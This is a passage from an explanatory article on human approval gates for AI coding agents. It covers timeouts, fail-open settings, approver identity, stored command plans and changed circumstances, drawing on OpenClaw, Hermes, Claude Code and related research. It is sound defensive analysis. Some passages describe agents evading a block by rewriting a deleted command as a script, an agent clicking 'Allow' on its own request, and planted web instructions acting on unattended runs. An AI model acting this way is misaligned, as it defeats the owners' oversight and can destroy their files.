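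A client can also safely send "allow" again, because the gateway finds the same answer on record and reports success without approving anything a second time. If Ana has changed her mind and sends "deny", the gateway returns the stored approval with a note that her new answer did not apply.

The gateway also has to prevent one approval from starting two runs. In the February code, using an "allow once" approval deletes the decision from memory, so a repeated attempt within the 15 seconds can't reuse it. This works, but it also removes the evidence that Ana approved the command. The July design keeps her decision on record and has a separate field to show that the approval has been used.

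Claude Code's channels have less protection here. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't acknowledge the notifications that a channel sends. After a channel passes on `yes kmbqt`, it gets no confirmation that Claude Code has applied the reply, and Ana finds out only when the agent carries on.

**Messages that arrive after the decision.** If Ben settles the request at 12:10 and a slow connection delivers the Telegram message at 12:11, Ana sees active buttons for a decision that is already final. Pressing one can't change the outcome, but their presence is confusing. In the July design, the gateway stores the location of each message once the app has accepted it, and checks the status of the request in the same database operation. If the request is already settled, the gateway immediately replaces or disables the buttons. It can't do this on QQ, a Chinese messaging app whose interface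 gave OpenClaw no way to edit or delete those messages, so Ana would learn the outcome only by pressing a button. OpenClaw planned to introduce the design in five stages, with this clean-up in the last.

### What survives a restart

A gateway may restart during Ana's lunch because of an update, a crash or a power cut. In the February code, pending requests existed only in memory, so a restart erased them. Ana's reply would then have referred to an ID that the new process had no record of.

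The July design keeps the records in SQLite, a database stored in a file, so they survive a restart of the gateway, but the waiting command does not. Each time the gateway starts, it gives its current run a new label and cancels every pending request that has an older one, giving the restart as the reason. It keeps settled records for 30 days, so when Ana opens the link after lunch, she sees that the gateway restarted and cancelled the request, and she can no longer approve it.

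OpenClaw's developers intended this. The information the process needs to run the command can include security-sensitive details, which they don't want to write to the database, and they did not design the pending command as a job that another process could take over. Ana loses little. She asks again, the agent proposes the deletion again, and she gets a new request with a new ID. She would lose more if the agent had spent an hour working out which of several thousand files to delete.

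Airlock writes each request to SQLite immediately so that it can recover from a crash, but saving a request doesn't by itself restore the connection the agent was waiting on. In Claude Code, a verdict must match the ID of an open request. If the session at home has ended, Ana's `yes kmbqt` matches no open request.

### Waits that outlast the agent

Some systems let the whole task stop and continue later. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure and hosts other people's programs, describes its system in *Human-in-the-loop patterns*. It uses a durable workflow, a program whose progress the hosting service saves step by step. When the program calls `waitForApproval()`, it can wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running.

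Cloudflare's example is an expense claim. A "validate" step checks the amount. The workflow then reports that it is waiting, and the agent adds the claim to a visible list of pending approvals. A manager has seven days to approve the claim, and the agent can send reminders in the meantime. Once the manager approves it, the workflow continues with a "process" step. Cloudflare expects a shorter wait, typically minutes, for questions from an MCP server, a program that supplies an agent with tools.

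Ana's clean-up could have the same form, with steps to measure the folders, propose a deletion, wait, delete and report. To continue after the wait, the service has to save more than her answer. Akka, which sells software for running agents this way, lists four things: the step where the run stopped; the proposed action, with its evidence and the policy that required a person; the people who could decide at that moment; and the deadlines. An agent also needs the conversation so far, because without it the model would have no record of why it chose `~/old-project`.

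According to Akka, the usual alternative is to save the request, end the run, and start a second run when the approval arrives. The second run has to rebuild the first run's context, and Akka warns that the two programs become inconsistent as developers change them. Akka has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the problem affects any agent whose second run doesn't receive the full conversation.

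Another approach leaves the history with the client, such as the user's browser, which sends it back with the approval. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, supports this in an "ephemeral" mode that needs no database on the server. The server validates the history but still relies on what the client sends. TanStack warns that the mode doesn't guarantee that a tool call runs exactly once or that a task survives a restart. TanStack offers durable recovery as a separate, optional layer.

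Even a durable workflow can repeat an action. Suppose the "delete" step runs `rm -r ~/old-project`, and the machine crashes after the folder is deleted but before the service records that the step finished. After the restart, a service that retries unfinished steps runs the command again. Usually `rm` would only report that the folder doesn't exist, but if Ana has meanwhile created a new `~/old-project`, the second run deletes it. A step that emails a client would send the email twice.

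The usual remedy is to make the step idempotent, meaning that a second run has no further effect. The step could move the folder to `~/trash/a7f3`, named after the approval, instead of deleting it. It would first check whether that path already exists and, if so, do nothing. Ana's new folder would then be safe, and a later job could empty the trash.

Repeating the step that asks the model for a proposal causes a different problem, because the model may not give the same reply twice. If the harness repeats that step after Ana has approved `rm -r ~/old-project`, the model might propose `rm -r ~/old-photos` instead. The workflow has to save the original proposal before it asks her, and run that saved command if she approves it.

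## What happens when nobody replies in time?

Ana may not answer the request to delete `~/old-project`. She might have missed the message because her phone was on silent. The gateway might have had nowhere to send it because no app that can show approvals was connected. Or the deletion might be part of the nightly clean-up, which runs while her household is asleep, so the owner knew in advance that nobody could reply. The harness then has to act without a decision. It can fail closed, which means blocking the command, or fail open, which means running it.

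Whether waiting helps depends on why nobody has replied. An approver who hasn't seen the message yet may still answer in ten minutes, but if the message was never delivered, they will answer only if they happen to open the right app. At three in the morning, when the approver is probably asleep, waiting just delays the rest of the job.

### How long the tools wait

By default, none of the systems below treats silence as approval, but they wait anywhere from a minute to indefinitely for a reply.

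| System | Documentation | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Nous Research, copy of 25 November 2026 | 300 seconds | Denies the command |
| Hermes Agent, older text | Nous Research, copy of 22 October 2026 | 60 seconds | Denies the command |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw, copy of 23 November 2026 | 30 minutes | Denies the command |
| Claude Code, ordinary prompt | Anthropic, copy of 3 November 2026 | No limit | The session stays paused |
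| Claude Code, deleting a critical path in auto or bypass mode | Anthropic, copy of 24 November 2026 (version 2.1.281 or later) | 2 minutes, at the terminal | Denies the command |
| Cloudflare's expense claim | Cloudflare, copy of 4 June 2026 | 7 days | The workflow stops with an error |

If the request goes out at 12:04, Ana can answer it in OpenClaw until 12:34. Hermes blocks the deletion at 12:09 if she hasn't answered. The owner can raise the Hermes limit, but the Discord buttons have a separate limit, also 300 seconds by default. If the owner raises only the general limit to half an hour, the buttons still stop working after five minutes.

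Claude Code's ordinary prompt has no deadline. This is safe for the files, but the work can stop for a whole night without anyone noticing. Users can set Claude Code to run a program, such as one that sends them a text message, whenever it needs approval for a tool. A separate event signals that a background session needs input, but it fires only while the user has "agent view" open, according to Anthropic's *hooks guide* (copy of 8 July 2026).

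The two-minute limit applies to deletions such as `rm -rf ~`, which Claude Code asks about at the terminal even in auto and bypass modes. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the model what to do instead, so the agent can carry on with other work. After three of these prompts expire in a session, Claude Code immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. An "ask" rule that matches the command removes the time limit.

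Cloudflare's example also schedules two steps before its deadline, a reminder four hours after the request and an escalation to a manager after 24 hours. Each step first checks that the request is still open. In the published code, both steps only write a line to a log, so a developer has to add the actual message. For the old project, escalation could mean asking Ben once Ana has been silent for an hour. He might know less about the folder than she does, but the command would still need a person's approval.

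### How likely is a reply in time?

A simple model illustrates how much the timeout matters, though it is not based on measurements of real approvers. Suppose Ana's reply times follow an exponential distribution with a median of ten minutes. Half of her replies then arrive within ten minutes, half of the rest in the next ten, and so on. The chance of a reply within *t* minutes is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10).

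Some tasks need several approvals in a row. Suppose the agent has to delete four folders and proposes each deletion only after Ana has answered the previous request. If her replies are independent, the chance that all four arrive in time is the chance that one does, raised to the fourth power.

| Timeout for each request | One reply arrives in time | All four arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7% | 0.002% |
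| 5 minutes | 29% | 0.7% |
| 30 minutes | 87.5% | 59% |

With Hermes's current five-minute limit, Ana would almost never get through the whole clean-up from her phone. With half an hour per request, about two tasks in five would still fail. The timeout would have to be about 63 minutes for a 95% chance that all four replies arrive in time.

A longer timeout also delays an agent that can't work while it waits. In this model, the average wait across answered and expired requests is 4.2 minutes with a five-minute timeout and 12.6 minutes with a 30-minute timeout.

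The same settings have a different effect at the terminal. If a user there has a median reply time of 20 seconds, 87.5% of their replies arrive within one minute. When Ana is at lunch, it takes half an hour for the same share to arrive. Hermes has one general timeout for both the terminal and the phone, so a value that suits the terminal is likely to be too short for the phone.

The exponential model fails when people are asleep or in meetings, because its predicted chance of a reply in the next half hour doesn't depend on how long they have already been silent. After half an hour of silence, that chance is still 87.5%. In reality, a long silence suggests that the person is away.

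Suppose that Ana is asleep or in meetings a third of the time, that she answers nothing then, and that no absence begins or ends during a wait. Of 120 requests, 40 arrive while she is away and 80 while she is available. She answers 70 of the 80 within half an hour, which leaves 50 unanswered, 40 of them because she is away. If the harness waits another half hour, she answers only about nine more, so doubling the timeout raises the share of answered requests from 58% to about 66%. After the first half hour, it would usually be better to ask someone else or save the task until she returns.

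Ana's replies also stop being independent. If they were independent, multiplying four 58% chances together would give a 12% chance that all four arrive within half an hour each. But if she is either available for the whole task or away for all of it, the chance is about 39%, two-thirds of the 59% in the table.

### When no approver can be reached

According to OpenClaw (copy of 25 November 2026), its `askFallback` setting applies when a command needs a person's approval but no approval interface is reachable or the prompt times out. The default, "deny", blocks the command. "Allowlist" runs it only if it matches the allowlist. "Full" adds no restriction beyond the security policy already in force.

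Even with "full", the allowlist still applies if the security policy requires it. Going by OpenClaw's November wording, this is what would happen to `rm -r ~/old-project` under each of the three values.

| Security / ask | Is the command on the allowlist? | Fallback "deny" | Fallback "allowlist" | Fallback "full" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allowlist / on-miss | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| allowlist / always | Yes | Blocks | Runs | Runs |
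| full / always | No | Blocks | Blocks | Runs |

In the first row, OpenClaw asks because no allowlist entry matches the command, so neither of the looser values helps. The fallback matters mainly for owners who want to be asked about every command, including those already on the allowlist. Even with "full", OpenClaw doesn't run code typed directly into a command if the owner has turned on `strictInlineEval`.

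The June documentation for OpenClaw 2026.6.9 described the `askFallback` setting "full" as "allow" and mentioned only the case where no interface was reachable. An owner might have chosen it so that work could continue while every approval app was offline. Under the November wording, "full" can also let a command run after Ana has received the request and not answered it. Anyone who chose "full" earlier in the year may want to check what it now covers.

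An approval app can be connected while nobody is looking at it. When a scheduled job runs a command on the gateway's own machine, OpenClaw sends the approval request only to connected approval clients, such as its web interface and its phone and desktop apps. It never sends these requests to chat channels, because a repeating job would post a new one each time. If a client is connected, the job waits as an interactive session would. If none is, OpenClaw denies the request immediately and adds instructions for changing the policy to the job's error message. A browser tab that Ana left open at the office would presumably count as connected, so the three o'clock job could wait half an hour with nobody there to answer.

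The approver can also be a model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where a permission classifier reviews actions. Anthropic says that if the request to the classifier fails or returns a reply that Claude Code can't read, Claude Code blocks the action rather than running it unreviewed.

### Runs with nobody to ask

When the harness knows from the start that nobody can answer, it can skip the wait. The three Hermes settings for unattended runs have these names in the copy of 25 November 2026 from Nous Research:

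- `cron_mode` covers scheduled jobs;
- `single_query_mode` covers a command-line session that answers one request and exits;
- `unattended_mode` covers runs started by other programs, including through a webhook, a message that one program sends to another when something happens.

Hermes blocks a dangerous command at once under "deny", the default. Otherwise, a nightly job that proposed four such commands would wait 20 minutes for replies that can't come. The alternative, "approve", runs every dangerous command in that kind of session except those on the fixed blocklist or covered by the user's deny rules. The older text lists only `cron_mode`.

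Hermes makes an exception for programs that can pass a question to a person, so a run that started without a chat or a terminal can still have an approver. For example, if a company builds its own web page on top of Hermes and connects it to the approval interface, Hermes sends the request there instead of blocking the command.

In Claude Code, the command `claude -p` runs a task without an interactive session, for example from a script. From version 2.1.302, such a run starts in Manual mode unless another mode has been set, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval. A developer can avoid these denials by writing allow rules or supplying a function that answers on the user's behalf. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode, intended for automated builds and tests, denies everything that would otherwise produce a prompt, including commands that match the user's "ask" rules.

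Developers using Anthropic's TypeScript kit may have another option. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an unofficial summary of changes to the documentation, by April a program that inspects tool calls could "defer" one, pausing the run until a person decides. The nightly clean-up could stop at the deletion and continue in the morning. Deferring suits a task whose later steps depend on the answer. If most of the work doesn't depend on it, denying the one command and finishing the rest loses less time.

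### When could a gate fail open?

The case for failing open is strongest when a command could prevent real harm and would do little damage if it were a mistake. Say a web server stops at three in the morning, and an agent monitoring it proposes `systemctl restart nginx`, which starts the server program again. Restarting a server that has already stopped could hardly make things worse. But Hermes lists service restarts among its dangerous commands, so with the default settings it blocks this one if nobody replies in time, and the site stays down until someone wakes up.

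But `cron_mode` doesn't distinguish between commands. An owner who sets it to "approve" for the sake of the web server also lets scheduled jobs run `rm -r ~/old-project`, or download a script and execute it unread. If one of these jobs reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, the attacker only needs the model to follow them, because no person reviews the commands.

Failing open also means that a command can run just because the person who received the request didn't refuse it in time. In the model above, with a five-minute timeout, 71% of the commands sent to Ana's phone would run before she replied, including any she would have refused. With a 30-minute timeout, one in eight still would.

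Owners can usually get the benefit with a narrower permission. When an owner answers "Always allow" to a request from a scheduled job on the gateway, OpenClaw saves a permission for that agent and job to run that exact command in the same directory and with the same environment. If the command differs by a single character or the owner changes what the job does, OpenClaw asks again. The job could then restart the web server every night, while any other unapproved command would still be blocked if nobody replied. In Hermes, the owner could save a permission for the whole class of service commands, but that class includes `systemctl disable`, which stops a program from starting when the machine next boots.

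Hermes fails open in one place, according to the older text from Nous Research. Before running a command, it can pass the command to Tirith, a separate scanner that looks for threats such as web addresses that use lookalike letters. By default, if Tirith isn't installed or doesn't reply within five seconds, Hermes goes ahead without it. This is easier to defend than running a command that nobody has approved, because the pattern checks still apply. Tirith also has no ready-made version for Windows, so failing closed could block commands on every Windows machine. But an attacker who can make the scanner time out also removes its protection. Owners can instead set Hermes to block commands whenever Tirith is unavailable.

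### What the agent is told

A model that can't tell whether a command ran may repeat one that has already taken effect. For commands on a connected machine, OpenClaw uses the result `SYSTEM_RUN_DENIED` only when the machine rejected the command, never when the command may have run.

The message returned to the model also needs to show whether a person refused. If Ana denies the deletion, she probably wants to keep the folder, but an expired request gives no information about what she wants.

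Hermes doesn't count a timeout as a denial, so asking again carries no penalty. According to Nous Research, Hermes discards the expired request, so nobody can reopen it, and tells the agent not to retry on its own in that turn. When Ana comes back at 12:40, she can write "go ahead and run that now". The agent then makes a new tool call, which produces a new request, and her "once" covers only that call. After a denial, Hermes tells the agent that the user rejected the command and that it must not retry, according to an April 2026 copy of the documentation on Mintlify.

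The ban on retries limits how many messages Ana receives. If the agent asked again each time a request expired, she would find eight requests at 12:40, seven of them no longer valid. Iddio, a proxy that holds agents' requests to servers until a person approves them, allows 30 seconds for a reply by default. It is designed for agents to retry, and each retry produces a new prompt. An agent that retried immediately could produce 72 prompts in the same 36 minutes.

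When a request times out, Iddio sends the agent an HTTP 403 ("forbidden") error and records the timeout separately in its audit log. The owner can later see that nobody answered, but the agent gets a denial. OneCLI similarly returns the same error, `manual_approval_denied`, for refused and expired requests, according to its *gateway errors* as of July 2026. If the gateway shuts down while holding a request, the agent gets a different error and may safely retry, because nobody has decided anything. Nobody has decided on an expired request either, so OneCLI's reasoning would support a separate error for that too. One practical advantage of using the refusal error is that agents are less likely to ask again.

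A harness can enforce the ban instead of leaving it to the model. El Bruno's *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) presents a small demo, built on Microsoft's Agent Framework, in which an agent asks to make a simulated purchase of ten shares. The user gets five attempts to answer, each lasting five seconds. An invalid answer such as "maybe" uses up an attempt, and a clear "no" ends the questions at once. After five attempts without a valid answer, the program denies the purchase.

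After any denial, the program refuses further approval requests without showing them until the user sends another prompt. It also limits how many rounds of requests the model can make. El Bruno's principle is "silence is not consent", but the code treats an expired request exactly like an explicit refusal. A user who looks away for 25 seconds therefore can't approve any other action the agent proposes in response to the same prompt. El Bruno chose short limits for a live demonstration and recommends that real applications set their own.

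### Agents that look for another route

An agent that can't run one command may try to reach the same goal with another. Nous Research says that when Hermes blocks a dangerous command in an unattended run, "the agent must find another path". In the nightly clean-up, a good path would be to leave `~/old-project` alone, clear a cache that the job is allowed to delete, and mention the old project in the morning report. But the agent could instead put the deletion in a script such as `tidy.py` and run the script from the shell, which the pattern list doesn't catch.

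Hermes closes part of this gap. If the agent submits the script through the separate tool for running Python code, the unattended settings apply to the whole script, and by default Hermes blocks it. When a command matches one of the user's deny rules, Hermes also tells the agent not to retry or rephrase it. This instruction is much clearer than "find another path", but the model may still misread or ignore it.

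El Bruno's program stops every later request for approval, whatever its wording, but it can't stop an action that doesn't need approval. If the agent had a second tool that could buy shares without asking, it could still use that tool after the user said no.

Claude Code's auto mode checks the effect of an action as well as its text. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. This would cover `rm`, `find` and a Python script if the classifier detects what each one does. It comes closer to refusing an approach rather than a single command, as Salerno and colleagues recommended.

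Claude Code also pauses auto mode after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user about the next action. An agent that keeps trying variants of a blocked command therefore soon reaches a person, if one is available. In a `claude -p` run without an approver, Claude Code can't ask anyone. It blocks the action but lets the run continue, so the agent can keep proposing variants, and the classifier has to recognise every one.

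## When is a late approval valid?

The agent proposes `rm -r ~/old-project` at 12:04, and Ana approves the deletion from her phone at 12:30. In those 26 minutes, the agent may have edited a script, Ben may have saved a file in the folder, or someone else in the chat may have typed "yes". Her answer should start the deletion only if five conditions hold:

1. The person who answered has the right to approve.
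2. The answer refers to this request.
3. The command hasn't changed since the request.
4. The circumstances that made the command acceptable still hold.
5. The harness uses the approval only as often as the approver allowed.

A harness can check most of this against its own records, but circumstances are harder to check because they depend on files and people outside its control.

### Who may answer

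Ana might have started the clean-up from a Telegram group with Ben and six friends. Everyone in the group could read the request and reply, so a channel that checks only which chat a reply came from would let any of them approve the deletion. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID rather than the chat's, and to relay permission prompts only through channels that do so.

The harness must then identify Ana's Telegram account. Anthropic's channels for Telegram and Discord do this by pairing. Ana sends the bot a private message, the bot replies with a code, and she approves the code in her Claude Code session. This links the account to someone who can use the terminal. Nous Research's *secure hermes on a work machine* describes a similar one-time code for Hermes, which the owner approves from the command line. Owners can also list the allowed accounts by ID. Without such a list,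 Hermes refuses all senders unless the owner has opened the gateway to everyone.

Pairing identifies an account, not the person holding the phone. A friend who picks up Ana's unlocked phone would pass the same check.

In OpenClaw, the person who starts a task doesn't have to be an approver. If one of the friends asked for the clean-up, OpenClaw would still accept an approval only from Ana or Ben. An owner can also name approvers who aren't otherwise allowed to give the agent commands in that chat. According to OpenClaw (copy of 23 November 2026), sending a request to a chat doesn't authorise everyone there to answer it. On Telegram, the whole group may see the request, but only accounts that the owner has configured as approvers or owners can answer it. In chats without a list of approvers, the person answering must already have permission to give the agent commands.

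Dashboards, phone apps and other programs that connect to the gateway need permission too. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* (copy of 30 October 2026), the `operator.write` permission lets a program send messages and invoke tools but doesn't include `operator.approvals`, the permission to answer approval requests. Administrators have both permissions.

OpenClaw tells owners to treat the right to approve as "remote-execution-grade authority", even for an app that shows only a small approval screen. An approver can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes, but someone who can also influence the agent, for example by sending it a message or planting text in a page it reads, may get it to propose the command they want and then approve it. A stolen approval credential can therefore be about as dangerous as a stolen remote login. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database,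 lists a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2 that let clients without this right approve or deny requests.

An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard might click "Allow" on its own request. OpenClaw's Mac app keeps its approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and refuses simulated input while a request is pending. OpenClaw says (copy of 25 November 2026) that these guards don't cover browser automation or other automation programs on the same Mac. It advises owners not to combine approval prompts with unrestricted computer control for a model they don't trust.

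All these permissions are designed for a gateway whose users broadly trust one another. For users who don't, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

### The same request and the same command

OpenClaw matches answers to requests mainly by request ID. It also ties each request to the gateway that issued it, so if Ana's phone app switches from her home gateway to one at work, an old approval can't settle any request at work. On WhatsApp, where approvers can answer with an emoji reaction, OpenClaw links the reaction to the request in the message they reacted to.

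Even when the answer reaches the right request, the machine might run something other than what Ana approved. This is a "time of check to time of use" fault, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, names *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first dedicated study of this fault in agents built on language models. *Mind the Gap* covers changes that happen between two of the agent's own steps, such as reading a file and then acting on its contents. In an approval, a person does the checking, and the time between check and use can be as long as a lunch break.

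OpenClaw's main protection is a stored plan. When the agent wants to run a command on a connected machine, that machine prepares the plan before anyone sees the request, and the gateway saves it with the approval record. The plan holds more than the command's text, because the same text can have different effects.

| Stored with the request | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact arguments | The agent changes `~/old-project` to `~/photos` |
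| Working directory | `rm -r old-project` deletes a folder of that name somewhere else |
| Environment variables set by the request | A new value for `HOME` makes `~` point to another directory |
| Path of the executable, where applicable | Another program called `rm` runs instead |

After Ana approves, the gateway sends the machine the stored plan, not whatever the caller supplies then. According to OpenClaw, if the caller had changed the command or directory in the meantime, version 2026.6.9 returned an "approval mismatch" error and ran nothing. In the copy of 25 November, OpenClaw discards such changes and runs the stored plan, but it still rejects changed environment variables.

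Both versions keep the altered command from running. With the newer one, Ana isn't asked a second time when the change was accidental. But if the agent named the wrong folder and corrects the command at 12:20, the correction no longer prevents the deletion. Someone has to deny the request or cancel the turn before the command starts.

A stored plan isn't enough for `python3 tidy.py`, because the agent can change what `tidy.py` does without changing the command. OpenClaw therefore also tries to take a snapshot of the script, and it denies the run if the file has changed before execution. This matters most when the agent can keep working during the wait, since it might revise the script after Ana has read it. An agent that waits for her reply is less likely to change the file, but a second session or another person could still do so.

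OpenClaw calls this file binding "best-effort" and documents several limits.

The approval is tied to one local file. If that file, `tidy.py`, loads a second file, `helpers.py`, that contains the deletion code, a change to `helpers.py` would presumably go unnoticed. So would a change to a text file that lists the folders for the script to delete.

If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file for a command of this type, it won't run the command based on an approval. This applies, for example, to package scripts such as a project's test command. OpenClaw suggests running them in a sandbox, or using an allowlist entry or full access if the owner accepts the wider risk. An owner who can't approve such a command once may therefore allow it permanently, with less protection than a single approval would have given.

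OpenClaw also checks whether the programs in a command are still the same. If a new program with the same name appears earlier in the search path, OpenClaw denies the run. It compares a program's contents only if the file is writable, and otherwise compares only its location. A system update that replaces `rm` in its protected directory would therefore pass. This seems reasonable, since anyone able to make that change already controls the machine.

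For commands on the gateway's own machine, OpenClaw records the programs before review and checks them again before launch. On a connected machine, the stored plan doesn't identify every program inside a shell wrapper, which is a command that starts a shell and gives it further commands to run. Say Ana approves a wrapper that runs `backup` and then deletes the project. OpenClaw starts checking the inner programs only when the approved command reaches the machine, so it doesn't detect the change if someone replaces `backup` before then.

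### When the command is the same but its effect has changed

At 12:15, Ben, who doesn't know about the clean-up, scans his tax documents and saves the only copy in `~/old-project`. Fifteen minutes later, Ana approves the deletion. She is authorised, the ID is right, and the arguments, directory, environment and executable all match the plan. OpenClaw runs the command and deletes Ben's scans.

Binding the command more thoroughly wouldn't have helped, because the folder's contents aren't part of the command. OpenClaw can compare a script with its snapshot because it can identify the file that Python will execute. To protect Ben's scans, it would have to account for the fact that the effect of `rm -r` depends on everything inside the folder. The relevant facts differ for every program. The effect of restarting a web server depends on who is using it, and the effect of `git push` depends on which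 commits exist when it runs. If Ana approves a command with a wildcard, such as `rm -r ~/old-*`, the shell works out which folders match only when the command starts, so the command would also delete a matching folder created at 12:20.

The harness can easily recheck circumstances that are in its own records. OpenClaw, for example, checks the command against the current policy immediately before running it. If the owner withdrew permission while Ana was deciding, the command doesn't run. A policy change that still allows the command doesn't stop it.

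Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, address the wider problem for databases and business software. In their example, an application approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid", and the company then blocks the vendor. The update is the same, but nobody would approve it now. Their program, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the task when the approval was given, and cancels it if that state changes. Each approval also has an expiry time and allows only one run.

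EffectMatch then checks the command's effects as well as its text. The application specifies beforehand which changes it will accept, in this example only one new status. EffectMatch runs the update in a database transaction, which keeps changes provisional until the program commits them. It lists every change, including any that the database made automatically, and compares them with the approved changes. If the update also added a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch undoes both changes and blocks the steps that depend on them.

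The researchers tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks whose correct results they had worked out independently. They repeated each task three times under every condition and introduced faults such as missing writes and altered values. EffectMatch completed all 36 normal runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. A simpler safeguard, which discarded changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117. The researchers chose the faults, however, and used systems where EffectMatch could hold the changes back. Someone also had to define the acceptable result in advance, which is easy for one invoice but laborious for a script that changes hundreds of files.

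`rm` has no such provisional stage. For shell commands, a harness has to approximate one with other methods.

### Four ways to deal with changed circumstances

A short expiry leaves less time for anything to change. How much this helps depends on how often changes happen. If they occur at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one during a wait of *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of minutes between changes.

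| Time from request to execution | One change a day on average | One change every ten minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3% | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 95% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | Practically 100% |

Cutting the timeout from 30 minutes to five lowers the risk by less than two percentage points for a folder that people rarely touch. In the earlier model of Ana's replies, it cuts the share of her replies that arrive in time from 87.5% to 29%. If a program writes to the folder every few minutes, the risk is large even with a five-minute limit. Expiry is most useful against very late approvals, such as a "Yes" on Monday to a Claude Code prompt open since Friday.

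A harness can instead check the relevant facts again just before execution. At 12:04 it could compute a fingerprint of the old project:

```sh
cd ~/old-project && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort | sha256sum
```

This lists every file, computes a short code from its contents, and combines the names and codes into a single value. If the value is different at 12:30, the harness prompts Ana again. Ben's scans would change the value. A faster check that looks only for recent modification dates could miss them, because a file moved into the folder usually keeps its old date.

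The harness has to compute the fingerprint itself, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could supply the wrong one. EffectMatch, by Zhang and colleagues, similarly bars the agent from defining the approved result or reporting the actual one.

Fingerprinting a folder requires the harness to read it twice, and each read of a 40-gigabyte folder takes 80 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. Harmless changes, such as a thumbnail file that the operating system creates, also make the harness ask again. A narrower condition, such as "no new documents", produces fewer false alarms but requires someone to decide in advance which changes matter.

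A small gap also remains between the second check and the deletion. *Mind the Gap* proposes closing such gaps by fusing the check and the action into one tool call, so that the model doesn't spend time reasoning between them. It also proposes a monitor that uses a model to label risky pairs of tool calls in advance, then stops the agent and alerts the user if one of those pairs occurs. Together with rewritten prompts, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. Fusing can't remove the wait for Ana, but a harness could fuse the last check with the deletion after she has answered.

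A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it, which gives the approver more to judge than the command alone. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would remove. `rm` has no equivalent option, but the harness could list the folder's contents. A list from 12:04 goes out of date just as the approval does, so it protects Ben's scans only if the harness lists the folder again at 12:30 and compares the two lists. A script's dry run is also only as reliable as the code that produces it.

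The last method is to make the deletion reversible by moving the folder to `~/trash/a7f3`, as in the earlier example, and emptying the trash a week later. Ben then has seven days to notice that his scans are missing. This also covers mistakes by Ana and changes that nobody thought to check for. But the disk is full, and moving a folder within it doesn't free any space.

Moving and checking work well together. Once Ana approves, the harness could:

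1. Rename the folder to `~/trash/a7f3`, so that nobody can save new files under the old path by accident.
2. Compute the fingerprint again in the new location.
3. Delete the folder if the fingerprint matches.
4. Otherwise, move the folder back and ask again.

This is close to EffectMatch's provisional change, and it frees the space within minutes. However, a program that already has a file open in the folder can keep writing to it after the move. A database can prevent such writes by locking the data, as EffectMatch does until it commits or undoes the change.

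EffectMatch can restrict an email or a payment to an outside company before sending the request, and it can examine the result afterwards, but it can't undo either one. The main protection is therefore to check preconditions before the request goes out.

### How often an approval counts

If Ana chooses "once", EffectMatch marks her approval as used before the first step that can change anything. If the machine crashes between the two, the approval stays used and Ana has to approve again, even though the deletion never began. Asking her again unnecessarily is less harmful than the repeated deletion described earlier, which a crash could cause if the harness marked the approval only after that step.

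Payments make the choice harder because the response can get lost, leaving it unclear whether the bank paid or never received the request. EffectMatch then records the result as unknown and holds back all dependent work. It treats a retry as a new action that needs a new approval, because otherwise one approval could lead to two payments.

Approving a command "once" limits how many times it runs but not how much it does. One approved script can delete a thousand folders. A command that adds an entry to the machine's scheduler runs once, but the entry can start a deletion every night, so the approver has granted a standing permission without choosing to.

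In version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw put three reactions under approval requests on Matrix, a chat network: a tick for "allow once", a cross for "deny", and an infinity sign for "allow always". An approver who meant to allow a command once could tap the wrong reaction and allow it permanently.

According to OpenClaw (copy of 25 November), an entry created by "allow always" now applies only to the exact arguments and directory of the original approval. Entries that OpenClaw generated before version 2026.8.1 have no directory attached and stop working after the upgrade. Owners who want to allow `rm` with any arguments have to write that entry by hand.

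A scheduled job's permission lasts until someone revokes it, unless the owner sets an expiry in days. A new default expiry applies only to later permissions, so the owner has to revoke old ones individually. Editing a job cancels its permission, and undoing the edit doesn't restore it. Revoking a permission stops future runs, but a run that has already used it may still start.

These limits keep the command and the job the same, but the circumstances can change every night. A job with permission to run `rm -r ~/exports` will delete whatever people have put there since the previous night. OpenClaw asks each time if the job runs a script file that could change, but not if it deletes a folder whose contents could change.

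## How often do people stop a dangerous command?

Ana's approval can meet all five conditions and still be a mistake, because none of them requires her to read the command. Suppose she has already approved forty harmless commands today, and the agent then proposes `rm -r ~/old-photos` instead of `rm -r ~/old-project`. A warning like Hermes's "recursive delete" would be the same for both. If she taps "Allow" out of habit, the harness has a valid approval and deletes her photos.

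Rubber-stamping means approving a request without examining it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests. Fatigue can lead to rubber-stamping, but someone in a hurry may also rubber-stamp the first request of the day.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (25 March 2026). In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. All three figures date from before auto mode became the default, so many users now see far fewer prompts.

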